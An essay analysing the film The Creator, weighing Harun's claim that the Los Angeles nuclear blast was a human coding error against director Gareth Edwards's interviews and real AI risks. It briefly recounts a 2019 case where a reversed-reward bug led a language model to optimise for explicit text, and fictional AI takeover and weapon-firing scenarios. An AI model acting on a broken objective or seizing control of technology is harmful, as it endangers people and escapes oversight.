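When the main story of *The Creator* begins, the disaster people fear from AI seems to have already happened. According to the official account, an AI built by the American government detonated a nuclear warhead over Los Angeles in 2055. Showbiz Junkies' *‘The Creator’ Trailer Reveals a World Destroyed by AI* reported that the teaser trailer opened with this version and added that the AI was meant to protect humanity. SlashFilm's *The Creator Ending Explained* points out that American officials deny being at war with New Asia itself, although NOMAD fires missiles into its territory.

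In 2065 Joshua is living undercover in New Asia, looking for Nirmata, the unknown architect of its AI. He has married Maya, who he believes is Nirmata's daughter. An American raid exposes him, and a strike from NOMAD appears to kill Maya. Five years later the army tells him she is alive and sends him back to find the weapon. He runs off with Alphie to look for Maya, until insurgents capture them both. The insurgents' leader is Harun, a simulant who was Joshua's friend before the raid.

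Harun tells Joshua that the blast was a human error, that the Americans blamed AI for it, and that AI would leave the West alone if it won the war. Joshua, who has learned that Maya is Nirmata, finds her in a coma and ends her life support. He then boards NOMAD with Alphie and dies destroying it.

### Harun's evidence

Published accounts of the scene agree closely on what Harun says. SlashFilm describes the blast as "a mere coding error". In Looper's *The Ending Of The Creator Explained*, he blames a programming error that humans caused, and We Got This Covered's *‘The Creator’ Ending, Explained* calls it a coding mistake. *The Creator Movie Discussion and Explanation* mentions a code glitch that the government "had to blame on someone". None of them describes a person firing the weapon on purpose.

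Harun offers no proof. He leads one side in the war and is talking to a prisoner from the other, so he has an obvious reason to say his side is innocent. Nobody in the film contradicts or investigates his claim. The Objective Standard's hostile review *The Creator, Directed by Gareth Edwards* (2023) complains that the audience can't tell whether the story is true or a smokescreen, or whether the American government knows.

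The simulants' behavior is the best support for Harun. They live peacefully among people in New Asia, and they want to destroy NOMAD but not American cities, which makes his promise to leave the West alone believable. Their behavior is much weaker evidence about the Los Angeles blast, because the system there was American and the film doesn't explain how an insurgent in New Asia learned what had gone wrong with it.

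Edwards hasn't settled who was to blame for the blast. He told TheWrap that what happened in Los Angeles didn't matter to the story, "only the fact that it was caused by AI". The interviewer then brought up Harun's line and asked whether humans had started the war. Edwards answered by citing Iraq, which the United States invaded over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. "We're very capable of doing this because we've done it," he said.

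In his first answer, AI is responsible for the blast, while his second suggests that it was falsely accused. Both could be right if an AI set off the warhead because of a mistake in its code and the government called it an attack. The parallel with Iraq is loose because the explosion in the film was real. A closer parallel is the mistaken belief, common among Americans in 2003, that Iraq had helped to carry out the attacks of 11 September, which were also real.

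### What "human error" can mean

A human error could be an officer firing the warhead by mistake, or a fault in ordinary launch software. AI would then not be to blame, and the West would have gone to war with it over something it didn't do. But if an AI controlled the warhead, the error could be a programmer's wrong instruction, such as one that made the AI treat a drill as a real attack. The AI would still have fired the weapon, even though the programmer made the error. Alignment research tries to prevent accidents of this kind.

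Harun's words fit the accident explanation better. He describes a coding error, which rules out the officer, and Edwards's remark that AI caused the blast also supports this explanation. But TheWrap's interviewer took Harun to be clearing AI altogether, and a bug in ordinary launch software would also be a coding error, so the dialogue leaves some doubt.

If the blast was an accident, Harun's defence is weaker than it sounds. He has shown at most that the AI did not mean to harm the people it killed.

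A harmless version of this accident happened at OpenAI in 2019, when researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. Ziegler and colleagues report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that a bug reversed the reward, so the model learned to write sexually explicit text, which raters had been told to rate lowest. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only when it had finished. Blaming the model would make little sense, though giving it control of a warhead would be a much worse mistake.

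Real nuclear warning systems have also failed through human error. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American air defence command and appeared on screen as a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty chip produced more false warnings. Officers checked other sensors, saw no missiles and stood down. A coding error could destroy Los Angeles only if somebody had removed that check or built a system that could bypass it.

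Before the blast, AIs in the film drive buses, police neighbourhoods and perform surgery. Banning them all would do little about the actual fault. A much narrower law requiring a person to approve any nuclear launch might have prevented it. A temporary halt could still be sensible while investigators found out what had gone wrong, but in the film the halt has lasted fifteen years and nobody seems to be looking for the error.

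The Objective Standard argues that if the AIs merely followed their programming, their programmers are the real threat, and the Americans should hunt the programmers instead. That would make sense if the blast were sabotage, but a programmer who made an honest mistake is probably no danger to anyone, while the faulty code stays dangerous until somebody fixes it. Looper's article on the ending interprets Harun's line as a message about accountability, since people would rather blame AI than themselves. That interpretation is fair, but accepting the blame wouldn't make the next system safe.

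### NOMAD, villains and empathy

Edwards did not want the Americans to be villains. He told Looper that if you ask people why they are doing something bad, they give you reasons, and you can see how they came to do it. He said there has typically been a misunderstanding. He thought that solving anything takes empathy, and that films are good at bringing an audience round to the opposite point of view.

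Edwards planned NOMAD with this in mind. He described it to Goldman as a physical version of invisible surveillance that could find and destroy anyone. People would celebrate it if it protected them and want it gone if its missiles threatened them. He meant the film to open from the point of view of the people it protected, with NOMAD as "the opposite of the Death Star", the planet-destroying station in *Star Wars*. The first cut ran about five hours and showed much more of NOMAD as a popular peacekeeping force, but a lot of that material was removed.

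The finished film is less balanced than Edwards intended. One American soldier threatens to shoot a girl's dog to get information, and another cuts off a dead scientist's face to get through a facial scanner. In *Review: The Creator* (2023), the reviewer for RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, was reminded of a comedy sketch in which two SS officers start to wonder whether they are "the baddies". Edwards also used the word, telling the Los Angeles Times that from AI's point of view, "we're clearly the baddie in that situation."

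Colonel Howell, who leads the hunt for Alphie, comes closest to the opponent he described. She has lost both sons in the war, and insurgents tortured one of them after a simulant seduced and tricked him. She also makes the film's best argument for fearing AI when she brings up the Neanderthals. "We raped and murdered them out of existence," she says, in a line that the technology news site GeekWire quotes. Researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals died out. Harun's story doesn't address her worry about meeting a more capable species, because that worry doesn't depend on what happened in Los Angeles. A villager in New Asia partly agrees with her, telling the soldiers that they can't beat AI because "It's evolution."

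The American government doesn't fully believe in its own ban on AI. Its army sends a robot into a village to blow itself up, and Alphie finds a room full of simulants aboard NOMAD, some with Maya's face. In its article on the ending, Looper speculates that the West wanted to destroy its rival's AI and then restart its own. The film doesn't confirm this, but keeping simulants aboard its main weapon is hard to reconcile with a belief that all AI threatens humanity.

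Alphie is harder to reconcile with Edwards's view that fear comes from misunderstanding. Joshua's friend Drew works out that her power over electronics will grow as she does, until she can control all technology on the planet. People would have reason to worry about anyone with that much power, even someone they understood perfectly. The people in the edit suite who asked Edwards whether he meant that AI would take over had noticed this possibility in his plot.

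Edwards told Film Stories that his answer was "Empathy and kindness will win." The smile that worried some viewers had an innocent cause. After about thirty takes in a quarry, the crew pretended to announce that seven-year-old Madeleine Yuna Voyles had won the Oscar for best actress. She teared up at the applause, then giggled at the absurdity when Edwards called for a reset.

Edwards may have begun with a different idea of AI. Buss reports for KCRW that the original screenplay "implied that AI should be stopped", and that this baffled Disney executives. But in the remark that follows, Edwards says only that something terrible happens in America and the West bans AI. The finished film has the same premise and is on the robots' side.

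Edwards's other interviews mostly count against Buss's version. He told the BFI that during the drive to Iowa, before he had written anything, he imagined people coming to kill the robots and one robot escaping, and then made that robot a child. But he told the Los Angeles Times that "the obvious starting point" was AI as the bad guy, and that this flipped once he looked at things from AI's side. He might have meant an early draft, or only the first idea anyone would have for such a film. Buss probably mistook the premise for the message, though only the early draft could settle the question.

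### How the film compares with the interviews

| Question | In *The Creator* | In Edwards's interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI want anything? | Yes, freedom and peace | ChatGPT doesn't; a future conscious machine would |
| Is it hostile? | It fights people who attack it | ChatGPT isn't; a conscious machine probably wouldn't hate its makers |
| Is fear of it justified? | Mostly not, if Harun is right | Past fears of technology were excessive, but AI will cause some deaths |
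| Is a ban wise? | No, it leads to a war | People won't want to go back, and he doubts anyone will stop AI |
| Where does the danger lie? | Faulty code, prejudice and NOMAD | Careless access, fake images and companies willing to gamble |

The film and the interviews agree most that fear of the machines is largely misplaced and that much of the harm comes from what humans do. Edwards told TheWrap, in the same answer as his remark about Iraq, that he worried more about whether people could trust information than about AI taking jobs, because it was becoming possible to fake convincing video of someone. That worry fits the film's plot, in which Joshua has heard two accounts of the blast, one from each side in a war, and cannot check either.

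The Creator portrays AI differently from how Edwards describes today's AI. When Drew's simulant girlfriend asks Alphie what she wants, Alphie answers, "For robots to be free," according to Movie Mistakes, a website about film errors. Edwards thinks ChatGPT wants nothing, so there is nobody in it to set free. The film's argument for treating simulants as equals therefore doesn't support his argument that today's AI is a useful tool.

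Edwards is also more hopeful about people in interviews than in his film. He told the Los Angeles Times that he was "100% sure" we would treat conscious machines as equals, because people already talk to objects as if they were alive. He gave the example of his girlfriend, who calls her car Shirley and talks to it when it struggles up a hill. In *The Creator*, half the world treats simulants as equals and the other half bombs them. That plot is a good reason to doubt his prediction, and so is the fact that people sell or scrap cars they are fond of.

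### Whether the film tells us anything about real AI

Edwards chose to make the simulants peaceful, so they aren't evidence that real machines would be, just as *The Terminator* isn't evidence that real machines would attack us. *The Creator* still gives a believable picture of how a country might blame an enemy for an accident and then be unable to stop fighting, which could happen whatever real AI turns out to be like.

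Critics who liked the film tended to praise its change of viewpoint. RNZ's reviewer called it intelligent and compared it to *The Terminator* "with the robots being given the right of reply". But the robots' viewpoint is really a human one. Edwards told the actors playing them "in your mind, you're a human", according to The Playlist's *Gareth Edwards Talks The Dangers & Advancement Of A.I.* (2023). He thus removed the main reason an AI might be hard to understand, which is that it may not think or feel as we do.

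Others found the treatment of AI confused. Justin Chang, in KQED's *Did AI Write This Film?*, called the film "ambitious but muddled". The Objective Standard objected that the film never makes clear whether the AIs can reason and decide for themselves, and so whether the Americans are fighting dangerous equipment or committing genocide. That complaint is a little harsh, because Alphie and Harun plainly make decisions, but it is fairer about the system in Los Angeles, which the audience never sees.

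Ranjay Krishna, a University of Washington researcher who studies how people and AI interact, enjoyed the film but gave its depiction of AI 1 out of 10 in GeekWire. He was struck that every AI had its own body and no connection to the others. Edwards's allegory about prejudice depends on this separation, which makes it plainly unjust to punish Harun for what another machine did in Los Angeles.

Real AI systems are much less separate from one another. A fault in one model will be in every copy of it. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed within five months, regulators around the world grounded every plane of that type, including those that had never had a problem. It would be reasonable to do the same with every copy of the system that destroyed Los Angeles, and Harun could fairly object only if he were running on different code.
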